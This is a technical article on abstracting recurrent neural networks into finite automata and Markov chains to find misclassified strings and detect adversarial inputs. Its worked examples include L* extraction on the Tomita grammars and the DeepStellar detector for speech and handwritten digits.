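# Using automaton abstractions of recurrent networks to detect adversarial inputs

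## Recurrent networks, hidden states and extracted automata

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one element at a time and carries a vector of numbers, called its hidden state, from each step to the next. The hidden state depends on everything the network has read so far. Engineers have built recurrent networks to transcribe speech, translate text and classify film reviews as favourable or unfavourable. These networks can fail on inputs that a person would find easy, and an attacker can deliberately cause such a failure with a small change to the input. One family of defences monitors the hidden states while the network runs. Researchers sort the hidden states into a finite number of groups, use trusted inputs to build a small model of the moves between groups, and flag a new input when its moves fit the model badly.

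Researchers began extracting automata (simple machines with a finite number of states) from recurrent networks in the early 1990s, according to Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020), in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*. They wanted to make the networks readable. A trained network stores what it has learned in weights that nobody can check by eye, but a person can draw a small automaton and follow its rules. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, point to credit scoring and medical diagnosis as fields where someone may have to validate a model before using it. Much of this early work, including Omlin and Giles's algorithm of 1996, dealt with small artificial languages whose rules the experimenters already knew. Researchers began using extracted automata against adversarial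 inputs only in the late 2010s.

### How a recurrent network processes a sequence

Let $x_1, x_2, \ldots, x_n$ be the elements of an input, such as words, characters or short slices of a recording, each in the form of a vector. The network starts from an initial hidden state $h_0$, usually all zeros, and applies one function at every step:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

The next hidden state is thus a function of the current hidden state and the current input. Another function computes the output from $h_t$. The state vectors are called "hidden" because someone who runs the network normally sees only its inputs and outputs.

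In the simplest design, the Elman network, $f$ is a weighted sum followed by a squashing function, for instance $h_t = \tanh(W h_{t-1} + U x_t + b)$. Training sets the weights $W$, $U$ and $b$, which then stay the same at every step. A toy network with a single hidden number, $W = 0.5$, $U = 1$ and $b = 0$, shows how the hidden state retains information about earlier inputs. On the input 1, 0, 0, its hidden state goes from 0 to 0.76, 0.36 and then 0.18. On the input 0, 0, 0, it stays at 0. The hidden states still differ after three steps, although the last two symbols of the inputs are identical.

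Elman networks are hard to train on long sequences because the error signal used to adjust the weights tends to shrink toward zero or grow without limit as it passes back through many steps. Two later designs reduce this problem. A long short-term memory (LSTM) network carries a second vector, the cell state, and has three learned gates that control how much it keeps from the past, takes in from the input and passes on. A gated recurrent unit (GRU) network works similarly but has two gates and no separate cell state. In an LSTM, the next hidden state depends on the current cell state as well as the current hidden state. Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2023) join the two vectors and treat the result as the network's state in *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*.

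An input's trace is the sequence of hidden states it produces. A trace holds far more information than the network's answer. The networks in *Towards Interpreting Recurrent Neural Networks through Probabilistic Abstraction* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) had hidden states of 512 numbers, so a ten-word review gives a trace of 5,120 numbers, while the classifier outputs a single label that depends only on the last step. An input may reach a label through an unusual sequence of hidden states, and the label alone would not reveal this.

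### Adversarial and out-of-distribution inputs

An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered, usually slightly, so that the network gets it wrong. One of the reviews in Dong and colleagues' data calls a film "a fine little amuse-bouche". Suppose an attacker replaced "fine" with "nice" and the classifier changed its output from favourable to unfavourable. The new review would be adversarial, since any reader would still take it as praise. In speech, the attacker might add faint noise to a recording, so that a listener hears the same sentence but the recogniser transcribes a different one. *DeepCruiser* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2018) lists the manipulation of Alexa and Siri through hidden voice commands among the known security problems of deep learning. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) uses the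 term more broadly, for any string outside the training and test sets that the network misclassifies, whether or not anyone produced it by altering a correct one.

*A Survey on Assessing the Generalization Envelope of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) defines out-of-distribution inputs as samples from a different distribution than the training samples. Examples are a recipe given to a film-review classifier and Finnish speech given to a speech recogniser trained only on English. Neither has to involve tampering, and the recipe may have no correct label. A detection method that reacts to unfamiliar traces could therefore flag a harmless recipe as readily as an attack.

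### Three finite-state models

A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) consists of a finite set of states, an initial state, a set of accepting states and a transition function that maps each state and input symbol to exactly one next state. The automaton accepts a string if it is in an accepting state after reading the whole string. The set of strings that a DFA accepts is a regular language.

The strings of 0s and 1s that never contain 000 form one of the seven Tomita grammars, a set of small regular languages on which researchers have long tested extraction methods. An automaton needs only four states to recognize this language. Three accepting states record whether the string so far ends in no 0, one 0 or two 0s. A third 0 in a row leads to the fourth state, which rejects and which the automaton never leaves. On 1001, the automaton finishes in the state for "no 0 at the end", so it accepts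 the string. On 10001, it enters the rejecting state at the fourth symbol and stays there.

In a probabilistic finite automaton (PFA), every transition has a symbol and a probability, and every state has a probability of stopping. Each state's stopping probability and outgoing transition probabilities add up to 1. The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities along its path, summed over all paths if there are several. A proof in *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marzouk, 2020) uses a PFA with a single state, which emits the symbol *a* and returns to itself with probability 1/2, and stops with probability 1/2. It gives the empty string probability 1/2, *a* 1/4, *aa* 1/8 and so on, and these values sum to 1. Dong and colleagues preferred PFAs to DFAs for film reviews because a DFA can only accept or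 reject, while the network produces a probability that a review is favourable.

A Markov chain is simpler still, because its transitions carry probabilities but no symbols. It has a set of states and, for every ordered pair of states, a fixed probability of moving from the first to the second. The probabilities out of each state sum to 1 and don't depend on how the chain reached that state.

### From traces to a model

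To build a finite-state model from a trained network, researchers generally proceed as follows:

1. Run the training inputs, or a sample of them, through the network.
2. Record the trace of each input.
3. Partition the hidden states into a finite number of groups, the abstract states.
4. Replace each vector in each trace by the abstract state to which it belongs.
5. Count the transitions between abstract states and turn the counts into a model.

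The procedure needs access to the hidden states. Some extraction methods, which *A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018) calls pedagogical, use only the network's inputs and outputs.

Researchers differ most over the partition. The oldest kind is an equal-width grid, which divides the range of each number in the vector into the same number of intervals. Wang and colleagues illustrate it with two intervals that meet at 0.5, so that the vector (0.6, 0.4, 0.2) becomes the cell (1, 0, 0). The number of cells grows exponentially with the length of the vector. With two intervals per number, a network with 8 hidden numbers has 256 cells, and one with 512 has about $10^{154}$, more than any data set could cover. In *DeepStellar*, Du, Xie and colleagues (2019) reduce the number of cells with principal component analysis, which finds the few directions along which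 the vectors vary most. They keep only the first $k$ directions and divide each into $m$ intervals, which gives $m^k$ cells, so three directions with five intervals each give 125 cells.

The alternative is k-means clustering. The analyst chooses a number $k$, and the algorithm looks for $k$ centres that minimise the sum of squared distances from the vectors to their nearest centres. It alternates between assigning every vector to its nearest centre and moving each centre to the mean of its vectors, until nothing changes. The clusters depend on how the vectors are distributed, whereas a grid depends only on their range. Take six one-dimensional hidden states: 0, 0.02, 0.31, 0.35, 0.98 and 1. A grid of three equal intervals has a boundary at 0.33, so it separates 0.31 from 0.35 and groups 0.31 with 0 and 0.02. The best k-means solution with three clusters keeps the three natural pairs together.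 However, $k$ has to be fixed in advance, and Weiss and colleagues warn that its value can greatly affect the result, especially if it is too small.

Suppose now that two training inputs have given the abstract traces A B B C and A B C C. Together they contain six transitions. Both moves out of A lead to B. Of the three moves out of B, one returns to B and two lead to C. The only move out of C returns to C. Dividing each count by the total for its starting state yields a Markov chain:

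| From | to A | to B | to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The chain also assigns probabilities to traces other than the two that produced it. It gives the moves in A B B B C a probability of 1 × 1/3 × 1/3 × 2/3, or 2/27, although no training input took that path. A trace that jumps straight from A to C gets probability 0, but we cannot tell from the counts whether such a jump signals an attack or merely a gap in the training inputs. With so few counts, the chain also looks more certain than it should, since the 1 in the last row rests on a single observation.

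To get a DFA from the same traces, the analyst also records which input symbol caused each move. If all three moves out of B happened on the symbol 1, the automaton would have to go to both B and C on that symbol, which a DFA cannot do. Wang and colleagues keep the most frequent move, B to C, and discard the other, whereas a probabilistic model can keep both. The network is deterministic, so the conflict comes from the partition, which groups into B vectors from which the network moves in different directions. A finer partition may remove the conflict, but it creates more states and leaves fewer observations for each. Finally, a standard minimisation algorithm merges DFA states that give the same result for every further input.

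### The clustering hypothesis

All this assumes that hidden states in the same group have something in common. This assumption is called the clustering hypothesis. As Muškardin and colleagues state it, the hidden states of recurrent networks tend to form clusters of semantically similar vectors. For example, two sentences with the same meaning but different wording should take the network through the same clusters.

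For a regular language, "similar" can be defined exactly. Two beginnings of a string are equivalent if adding the same continuation to both always gives two valid strings or two invalid ones. In the language without 000, the beginnings 10 and 110 are equivalent because both end in a single 0, so the same continuations are valid after each. The beginning 100 is not equivalent to them, because one more 0 makes the string invalid. The clustering hypothesis predicts that a well-trained network's hidden states after 10 and 110 fall into the same cluster, and its hidden state after 100 into another. In the strict version that Marzouk describes, the clusters correspond to the states of the smallest DFA for the language.

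Film reviews and speech have no known automaton to compare with, so the hypothesis there is looser and says only that nearby hidden states behave alike. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) lists DFAs, PFAs, weighted automata and hidden Markov models among the models researchers have extracted using clusters.

### Fidelity and AUROC

Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the extracted automaton and the network give the same answer. Dong and colleagues compute it over a test set $T$ as

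$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{\text{number of } x \in T \text{ with } A(x) = R(x)}{|T|}$$

where $A(x)$ is the automaton's answer and $R(x)$ the network's. Fidelity differs from accuracy, which compares answers with the correct labels. Imagine ten reviews, of which the network classifies eight correctly. If the automaton agrees with it on nine, both mistakes included, fidelity is 90% and the automaton's accuracy is 70%. An automaton with high fidelity reproduces the network's errors along with its successes, as it should if its purpose is to imitate the network. Fidelity on ordinary inputs does not measure how well the automaton exposes altered ones.

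Many researchers evaluate detectors using the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of adversarial inputs that a detector catches against the share of benign inputs that it flags by mistake, as its alarm threshold varies. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) interprets the area as the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. For an attack detector, this is the probability that it ranks a random adversarial input as more suspicious than a random benign one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, and a perfect ranking gives 100%.

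Suppose a detector scores inputs by how similar their traces are to normal ones, so that a low score is suspicious. Two benign inputs score 0.8 and 0.6, and two adversarial inputs score 0.7 and 0.3. The AUROC is the share of the four adversarial-benign pairs in which the adversarial input scores lower. The input at 0.3 scores lower than both benign inputs, and the input at 0.7 scores lower than only the one at 0.8. Three of the four pairs are therefore ranked correctly, so the AUROC is 75%.

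The figure does not depend on a particular threshold or on how common attacks are. Evaluators usually balance their test sets, with about as many adversarial inputs as benign ones, but attacks may be rare in deployment. If 10 of 10,000 inputs are adversarial, and a detector catches 9 of them but also flags 5% of the benign inputs, it raises about 500 false alarms and less than 2% of its alarms are genuine.

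## Finding misclassified strings by comparing a network with its automaton

When researchers train a network on a regular language, a DFA for the language gives the correct answer for every string. They can therefore search for the network's mistakes without labelling strings by hand, and when the network disagrees with an extracted automaton, they can tell which is wrong. Nobody can do this automatically for film reviews or speech, so regular languages are useful for testing how reliably a disagreement indicates a mistake by the network.

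### The Tomita grammars

Tomita published the seven grammars in 1982. All of them use only the symbols 0 and 1.

| Grammar | Valid strings |
|---|---|
| 1 | only 1s |
| 2 | repetitions of 10 |
| 3 | no odd-length run of 0s anywhere after an odd-length run of 1s |
| 4 | no 000 |
| 5 | an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s |
| 6 | the number of 0s minus the number of 1s is a multiple of 3 |
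| 7 | some 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s, where any of the four runs may be empty |

The DFA for grammar 5 has four states, one for each combination of odd and even counts of 0s and 1s. On 0110 it starts in "both even", moves to "odd 0s" on the first 0, to "both odd" on the first 1, back to "odd 0s" on the second 1, and to "both even" on the last 0. Only "both even" accepts, so 0110 is valid. Any single edit to the string (inserting, deleting or replacing one symbol) makes at least one count odd, so the string becomes invalid.

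### Learning an automaton by querying the network

Weiss and colleagues extract a DFA with L\*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. L\* learns an unknown regular language from a teacher that answers two kinds of query. The teacher answers a membership query by reporting whether a given string belongs to the language. It answers an equivalence query by reporting whether a proposed DFA is correct and, if it isn't, supplying a counterexample, which is a string that the DFA misclassifies.

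On Grammar 5, L\* begins with membership queries for the empty string, 0 and 1. Only the empty string is valid, so L\* creates an accepting state and a rejecting state. Queries for 00 (valid) and 01 (invalid) determine the transitions out of the rejecting state. The resulting two-state DFA rejects 11, which is valid, so the teacher returns it as a counterexample. L\* had assigned 0 and 1 to the same state, but appending a 1 to each gives an invalid string (01) and a valid one (11), so L\* gives 1 its own state. The three-state DFA wrongly accepts 010. This counterexample separates 01 from 0 in the same way, and adding a fourth state for 01 makes the DFA correct.

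Weiss and colleagues use the trained network as the teacher, so L\* learns the language the network accepts, including its mistakes. Membership queries are easy to answer by running the string through the network. Equivalence queries are hard because nobody can run infinitely many strings to check that the DFA and the network always agree. Random testing is one substitute, but it may take very long to find a difference when the two are nearly the same.

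Their solution is to compare the proposed DFA with a coarse partition of the hidden states. The partition starts as a single abstract state that covers everything. The first hidden state to reach an abstract state determines whether that abstract state accepts and where its transitions lead. The comparison then goes as follows:

1. Explore the DFA and the partition in parallel, one symbol at a time, with shorter strings before longer ones.
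2. At each hidden state, check the network's answer against the DFA's. If they differ, return the string to L\* as a counterexample.
3. Record which DFA state goes with each abstract state. If one abstract state turns out to go with two different DFA states, there is a conflict. L\* proposes only minimal DFAs, so some continuation must lead to acceptance from one of the two DFA states and to rejection from the other.
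4. Append this continuation to the strings that reached the abstract state, and run them through the network. If the network contradicts the DFA on any of them, that string is a counterexample. If it agrees with the DFA on all of them, the partition is too coarse, so split the abstract state and start again.

Suppose L\* proposes the correct DFA for grammar 5 while the hidden states after 1 and after 000 share an abstract state. Appending a 1 to each string gives 11, which the DFA accepts, and 0001, which it rejects. If the network classifies both strings the same way as the DFA, the procedure splits the abstract state. If the network accepts 0001, the DFA does not match the network, and the procedure returns 0001 to L\* as a counterexample.

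A support vector machine, a classifier that separates two sets of points by the widest possible gap, makes the splits. Each split adds only one abstract state, so the partition stays small even when the hidden states are long vectors. The first split instead cuts the space along the ten dimensions in which the conflicting hidden states differ most, which can create up to 1,024 cells. Without this larger split, the procedure might settle on a tiny, wrong DFA. For the same reason, the user supplies one valid and one invalid string at the start.

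The procedure stops when it finds no more conflicts or when time runs out, and returns the last DFA that L\* proposed. Every counterexample is a real difference between the DFA and the network, because the procedure checks each one against the network. Finding no further conflicts doesn't prove that the two are equivalent, as Weiss and colleagues acknowledge.

### Errors behind perfect test scores

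On networks that had learned the Tomita grammars, the method recovered the correct DFA in under two seconds each time. The results were more interesting for networks with perfect scores on harder languages. One LSTM had learned to recognise simple email addresses and made no mistakes on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the extraction found that this network accepted 25.net, 5x.nem and 2hs.net, none of which has an @ sign. Random sampling found no counterexamples in 400 seconds.

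A counterexample to the DFA may be a mistake by either the network or the DFA. Of the seven generated in the email run, the network misclassified three and the DFA misclassified four. Telling them apart required the known definition of the language.

Another LSTM was trained to accept strings with the digits 1 to 5 in order and lower-case letters scattered among them. It too had perfect training and test scores. After 9.5 seconds, L\* proposed exactly the right DFA for the language. After another 85 seconds, the search found that the network accepted aca11, which is not in the language because it contains no 2, 3, 4 or 5. L\* then changed its DFA to match the network. By the end of the 400 seconds, the DFA had 118 states and agreed with the network on the whole training set, but it described the language less accurately than the one proposed at 9.5 seconds.

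In the 2024 extended version, Weiss and colleagues treat such growth as a symptom in itself. If a small DFA could recognize the language but the extracted one is large and complex, they conclude that the network has failed to learn the intended rule. In an extreme case, the DFA extracted from the email network had reached 134 states after three minutes, and its accuracy on the training strings was still close to chance. The extraction exposed errors but never produced a usable model.

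Random sampling does better in Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2020), in *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*. They start from a specification, a DFA that accepts every string the network may accept, and look for strings that the network accepts outside it. Their method checks each DFA that L\* proposes against the specification straight away. A string that violates the specification in the DFA may be spurious, because the DFA can be wrong about the network, so they run it through the network before reporting it. They compared this with random sampling and with extracting a complete DFA first, on 138 artificial cases:

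| Method | Cases with an error found | Average time | Average length of the string found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 122 | 92 s | 111 |
| Extract a DFA, then check it | 30 | 444 s | 7 |
| Check during extraction | 109 | 21 s | 11 |

Of the methods compared, random sampling found errors in the most cases. Using the automaton was faster and produced shorter strings, which are easier to diagnose. The automaton also helped Khmelnitsky and colleagues generalise from single errors. In one case, the network wrongly accepted abcee, and the extracted DFA contained a loop on abce. They repeated the loop up to 100 times, and the network wrongly accepted every resulting string. They found such families of errors for 81 of their 109 counterexamples.

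Muškardin, Aichernig and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Finite State Models from Recurrent Neural Networks*, search for differences between the network and the automaton without using the network's hidden states. They use the automaton learned so far to choose which strings to test, and look only at the network's outputs. Their tests found counterexamples to automata learned by other extraction methods, and they propose using the technique to find adversarial inputs.

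### Robustness to single edits

Weiss and colleagues found misclassified strings, but not by altering correctly classified ones. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) study small alterations in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction*. We can usually assume that a tiny change to an image leaves its correct label unchanged, but we can't assume this for strings. Under grammar 4, inserting a 0 into 1001 can give 10001, which is invalid, so the network should change its answer. Replacing the second 0 with a 1 gives 1011, which is still valid, so a change of answer is an error. Wang and colleagues therefore count an edited string as adversarial only if the true DFA gives it the same label as the original and the network does not.

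They use the average edit distance to measure how much room a grammar leaves for such edits. For each string of a given length, they find the fewest insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn it into a string of the same length with the opposite label. They average this number separately over the valid and invalid strings, then take the mean of the two averages. At length 14 the result is 4 for grammars 1 and 2, 1.75 for grammar 7, 1.30 for grammar 3, 1.22 for grammar 4 and 1 for grammars 5 and 6. They take a low value as a sign that a grammar is complex and hard to learn robustly.

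The average can be misleading, though. Under grammar 1, a random string of length 14 needs about seven edits to become all 1s, but the all-1s string needs only one to become invalid, so the average is about four. Valid strings of grammars 1, 2, 5 and 6 have almost no valid neighbours, so Wang and colleagues tested robustness only on grammars 3, 4 and 7.

For each network they drew strings of length 200, much longer than the training strings, that both the network and the true DFA classified correctly. They then generated the strings one edit away and discarded those whose true label had changed. If the network misclassified any of the rest, the original counted as vulnerable. With $T$ originals, of which $c$ are vulnerable, the adversarial accuracy is

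$$\gamma = 1 - \frac{c}{T}$$

Wang and colleagues ran 30 trials, each with 100 valid and 100 invalid strings, on five kinds of network: Elman, LSTM, GRU, second-order and multiplicative-integration. The last two multiply the hidden state by the input instead of only adding them. Nearly all the scores were between 0.96 and 1. The exception was the Elman network on grammar 3, which scored 0.04 on valid strings. They attribute this low score to the network's failure to generalise to long strings. The second-order and multiplicative-integration networks had no adversarial strings, and no network had any on grammar 4.

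The network could score 0.04 and still classify most long strings correctly, because a string counts as vulnerable if any one of its several hundred neighbours is misclassified. If a network misclassified 1% of long strings at random, a string with 300 valid neighbours would have a 95% chance of counting as vulnerable. The results also fit the complexity measure poorly. Grammars 3 and 4 have similar average edit distances but very different scores, and grammar 7, supposedly the easiest of the three, produced adversarial strings for the Elman, LSTM and GRU networks. Wang and colleagues suspect that the networks overfitted on grammar 7 because its training data were very unbalanced.

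### When a disagreement is a warning

All these researchers search for errors offline, before anybody relies on the network. A false alarm then requires one extra check, either against the true DFA or by a person. Flagging inputs in operation is harder because the monitor has to judge each input as it arrives, without knowing the correct answer. If the true DFA were available, one could use it in place of the network and would not need a detector.

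Wang and colleagues suggest using an extracted DFA as a substitute for the true one. Whether this works depends on which model makes more mistakes. Let $e_R$ be the network's error rate, $e_A$ the automaton's, and $d$ the share of inputs on which they disagree. With only two possible labels, exactly one of them is right in every disagreement. Inputs that both get wrong add equally to the two error rates, so the difference $e_R - e_A$ comes entirely from the disagreements. The share of disagreements in which the network is wrong is therefore

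$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{e_R - e_A}{2d}$$

This exceeds one half only if the automaton has a lower error rate than the network. Both error rates have to be those for the inputs the detector receives in use, and an attacker can change these rates.

Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud, in *Extracting deterministic finite automata from RNNs via hyperplane partitioning and learning*, provide figures to which we can apply the formula. They follow Weiss and colleagues but split an abstract state with a flat boundary halfway between two conflicting hidden states, which takes less time than fitting a support vector machine. They limited each extraction to ten seconds and tested 27 languages, with an LSTM and a GRU network for each. Three of their networks show how differently a disagreement can turn out (the last column is approximate, because it comes from rounded figures):

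| Network and language | Network correct | DFA correct | DFA agrees with network | Disagreements in which the network is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, strings that contain 00 | 95% | 99% | 95% | 90% |
| LSTM, strings whose fifth symbol from the end is 1 | 99% | 68% | 68% | 2% |
| LSTM, Tomita grammar 5 | 83% | 83% | 100% | no disagreements |

For the GRU network, a disagreement with its DFA is a good warning of a misclassified string. For the first LSTM it is nearly always a false alarm, because the extraction ran out of time and returned a poor DFA. The LSTM for grammar 5 misclassifies 17% of strings with no warning, since its DFA reproduces all its mistakes. An extraction method that aims for perfect fidelity is therefore aiming for a DFA that gives no warnings. Disagreement helps only where the extraction has simplified the network's behaviour and lost some of its errors, as L\*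 had done with the digit-counting network after 9.5 seconds. Other experiments have found extracted rules that classify long strings more accurately than their network, but this is not reliable. When Wang and colleagues flipped four training labels, a multiplicative-integration network still classified at least 99% of strings correctly under grammar 7, while its extracted DFA agreed with it on only 40%.

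### Large vocabularies

For each known state, L\* needs a label for every one-symbol extension followed by each continuation it uses to tell states apart. Grammar 5, with four states, two symbols and three continuations, requires 24 labels. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the same states and continuations would require about 120,000, and a model of real text would need far more states. The largest alphabet in Weiss and colleagues' experiments had 38 symbols, and on film reviews L\* extraction ran out of time. L\* also tolerates no noise, so each irregularity in the network's behaviour can add states. Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig (2023) point to an alternative learning algorithm, KV, which takes one round per state and can therefore stop early when no finite automaton fits the network. This limits the time spent on such networks but does not reduce the vocabulary.

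*Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, by Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025), learns an automaton without queries. It builds a tree from recorded traces and merges states that give the same answer and have similar hidden states. The automaton's transitions carry ranges of numbers instead of single symbols, so the alphabet can be infinite. Ranges that are too broad can make the automaton accept strings that the network rejects, and too few traces can make it reject strings that the network accepts. Either error would cause false alarms in a detector.

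Slimi and colleagues tested the method on the Tomita grammars and on versions of them that replace the symbols with numbers from −10 to 10. The automata agreed with the networks on every test string. But the networks were almost perfect, so there were hardly any errors to detect. The numerical languages also depend only on whether each number is negative, so they are effectively two-symbol languages. To apply the method to a vocabulary, someone would first have to sort thousands of words into a few classes that the network handles alike. If the classes are too coarse, two traces with the same sequence of classes can end in different answers, and the method cannot build a faithful automaton.

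## DeepStellar: a grid-based Markov chain for speech and handwritten digits

L\* needs a finite alphabet, which speech lacks because the short slices that a recogniser reads hardly ever repeat. DeepStellar, by Du and colleagues, therefore builds its model by counting only the moves between groups of hidden states, without recording the inputs. Its detector compares an input's trace with the traces of other inputs that receive the same answer, rather than checking whether an automaton agrees with the network, on the assumption that an altered input reaches that answer by a different route.

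They tested the detector on DeepSpeech, Mozilla's open-source speech recogniser, and on small networks trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits.

### From hidden states to a grid

DeepSpeech 0.1.1 contains a bidirectional LSTM, which reads a recording both forwards and backwards and has a state vector of 4,096 numbers. Du and colleagues ran the network on 193,284 recordings from Common Voice, Mozilla's public collection of spoken sentences. They fitted the principal component analysis to a random 20% of the state vectors, divided each of the first $k$ directions into $m$ equal intervals, and counted the moves between the resulting cells to build a Markov chain.

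DeepStellar writes a grid as $(k, m)$. On the (3,10) grid, the training recordings visited 595 of 1,000 cells and produced 13,643 different transitions between them. On (3,40), the same recordings visited 26,154 of 64,000 cells and produced almost 2.5 million different transitions. On the finest grid, (6,40), they visited 15.8 million of about four billion cells.

Du and colleagues preferred a grid to k-means because of the amount of data. In *DeepCruiser*, the predecessor of DeepStellar, they ran a fifth of the training data through a newer version of DeepSpeech and obtained about 90 billion numbers, or some 720 gigabytes. A grid requires only the range of each direction, whereas k-means has to compare every vector with every centre many times.

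In the earlier *DeepCruiser*, they also sorted the inputs into cells and estimated separate transition probabilities for each input cell, which makes the model a Markov decision process. DeepStellar has a single set of transition probabilities for each state, whatever the input. *A Quantitative Analysis Framework for Recurrent Neural Network*, a shorter paper about the software by Du, Xie and colleagues, lists restoring the input labels as future work.

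### Measuring the overlap of two traces

To compare two traces, Du and colleagues use the Jaccard index, which is the number of items that two sets share divided by the number of items in at least one of them. Let $S_x$ be the set of abstract states that input $x$ visits and $T_x$ the set of transitions it makes. The two measures are

$$\text{STSim}(x,y) = \frac{|S_x \cap S_y|}{|S_x \cup S_y|} \qquad \text{TTSim}(x,y) = \frac{|T_x \cap T_y|}{|T_x \cup T_y|}$$

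Both range from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical sets).

Suppose one input has the abstract trace A B B C D and another has A B C C E. Together they visit five states and share three of them (A, B and C), so STSim is 0.6. The first makes the transitions AB, BB, BC and CD, and the second makes AB, BC, CC and CE. They share two of the six distinct transitions, so TTSim is 0.33. TTSim is often lower than STSim because traces can pass through the same states in a different order. Du and colleagues compare recordings of "this book is about science" and "this book is about literature" on a (3,5) grid. The traces are close together at first and separate towards the end, with an STSim of 0.71 and a TTSim of 0.64.

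Neither formula contains a probability, so a transition that accounts for nine tenths of the moves out of a state has the same weight as one that occurred in a single training recording, or in none. Repetition has no effect either. The first trace could stay in B for a hundred steps without changing its STSim or TTSim with the second. The formulas also don't account for distance. If D and E are neighbouring cells, two almost identical vectors on either side of the boundary count as a complete mismatch. The detector thus needs the grid but not the Markov chain. Du and colleagues use the chain's probabilities elsewhere, to measure how thoroughly a set of test inputs exercises the network, so their detection results don't test whether improbable transitions reveal an attack.

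The overlap is very sensitive to cell width. In *DeepCruiser*, Du and colleagues altered each of 100 recordings in 100 ways, for instance by adding a little noise or changing the speed or volume, with settings meant to leave the words just as clear to a listener. On a (3,10) grid, more than 90% of the altered recordings had a state overlap of at least 0.3 with their originals. On a (3,100) grid, more than 85% had an overlap of 0.1 or less. They took this as a sign that finer grids are more precise, which makes sense for generating varied test inputs. This sensitivity is a drawback for a detector, because harmless changes also remove most of the overlap.

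### References that share the network's answer

Someone who receives a suspicious recording has only the recording and the network's answer, without the original for comparison. The detector therefore looks for references, which are trusted inputs that produce the same answer. Du and colleagues explain the idea with a picture of a panda that an attacker has altered so that the network classifies it as a gorilla. The picture still looks like a panda, so they expect its trace to differ from those of real gorilla pictures.

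The detector processes a new input in four steps:

1. Run the input through the network and record its answer and trace.
2. Obtain references for that answer. For a digit, these are 50 training images of the digit the network named. For speech, a text-to-speech program (Google's, in the experiments) reads the transcript aloud, and its recording is the reference.
3. Run the references through the network and compute STSim or TTSim between the input and each of them.
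4. Average the similarities and pass the average to a classifier, which decides whether the input is adversarial.

The classifier is a linear regression trained on labelled benign and adversarial inputs. Its only feature is the average similarity, so it can learn only a threshold and which side of it the adversarial inputs lie on. The AUROC does not depend on the threshold, so it measures how well the average similarity itself ranks the inputs.

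DeepStellar needs labelled attacks, unlike a monitor built only from normal behaviour. Before using it, the owner of a speech recogniser has to attack the recogniser and collect the results. Du and colleagues took about 12 days on four graphics processors to make 1,100 adversarial recordings.

### The attacks

For speech, Du and colleagues altered each of 100 benign recordings once for each of 11 spoken commands, which produced the 1,100 adversarial recordings. They used the Carlini–Wagner attack, which makes small adjustments to the sound wave until the recogniser outputs the chosen text. They used the 800 recordings aimed at eight of the commands for training and the 300 aimed at the other three for testing. They also added 1,100 benign recordings, again split 800 to 300. They had hoped to include DeepSpeech 0.3.0, but the attack software was incompatible with it.

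For digits, they trained an LSTM and a GRU network, each with a hidden state of 128 numbers and a test accuracy of almost 99%. They attacked each network with three methods. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel by the same small amount, in whichever direction increases the network's error. The basic iterative method (BIM) does this repeatedly in smaller steps. DeepFool looks for the smallest change that changes the network's answer. For each method they used 9,000 adversarial and 9,000 benign images, 70% for training and 30% for testing. The shorter paper reports the same AUROC values but gives 5,000 adversarial samples per attack, and neither paper explains the difference.

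### Results on thirteen grids

The table gives the AUROC in percent for DeepSpeech 0.1.1 and for the digit LSTM under FGSM. "States" is the number of cells that the training inputs visited.

| Grid | States, speech | STSim, speech | TTSim, speech | States, digits | STSim, digits | TTSim, digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2,5) | 26 | 49.78 | 67.67 | 28 | 77.97 | 79.80 |
| (2,10) | 88 | 59.52 | 84.73 | 93 | 83.13 | 84.29 |
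| (2,20) | 325 | 80.90 | 81.24 | 340 | 83.37 | 84.71 |
| (2,40) | 1,221 | 81.00 | 50.00 | 1,267 | 79.95 | 88.01 |
| (2,80) | 4,700 | 70.25 | 50.00 | 4,719 | 90.54 | 96.55 |
| (3,5) | 107 | 69.41 | 85.40 | 109 | 86.95 | 85.31 |
| (3,10) | 595 | 89.26 | 85.19 | 632 | 90.05 | 89.74 |
| (3,20) | 3,811 | 85.25 | 50.00 | 3,806 | 89.40 | 92.62 |
| (3,40) | 26,154 | 50.49 | 50.00 | 21,458 | 90.56 | 93.79 |
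| (3,80) | 183,724 | 50.00 | 50.00 | 78,259 | 96.63 | 93.64 |
| (6,10) | 65,550 | 75.82 | 50.00 | 24,276 | 89.81 | 86.68 |
| (6,20) | 1,373,236 | 50.00 | 50.00 | 110,325 | 86.94 | 84.53 |
| (6,40) | 15,804,002 | 50.00 | 50.00 | 194,765 | 85.94 | 92.17 |

For speech, whether the detector works depends on the grid. STSim reaches 89.26% on (3,10) but drops to 50.49% on (3,40), which is no better than guessing. Half of the 26 speech results lie within one point of 50%. On fine grids, recordings and references probably no longer share any cells, so every input gets the same score. STSim probably fails on the coarsest grid for the opposite reason, that most recordings pass through nearly all of its 26 states. TTSim still partly works there because the 26 states have 187 transitions between them, but it stops working sooner than STSim as the grid gets finer.

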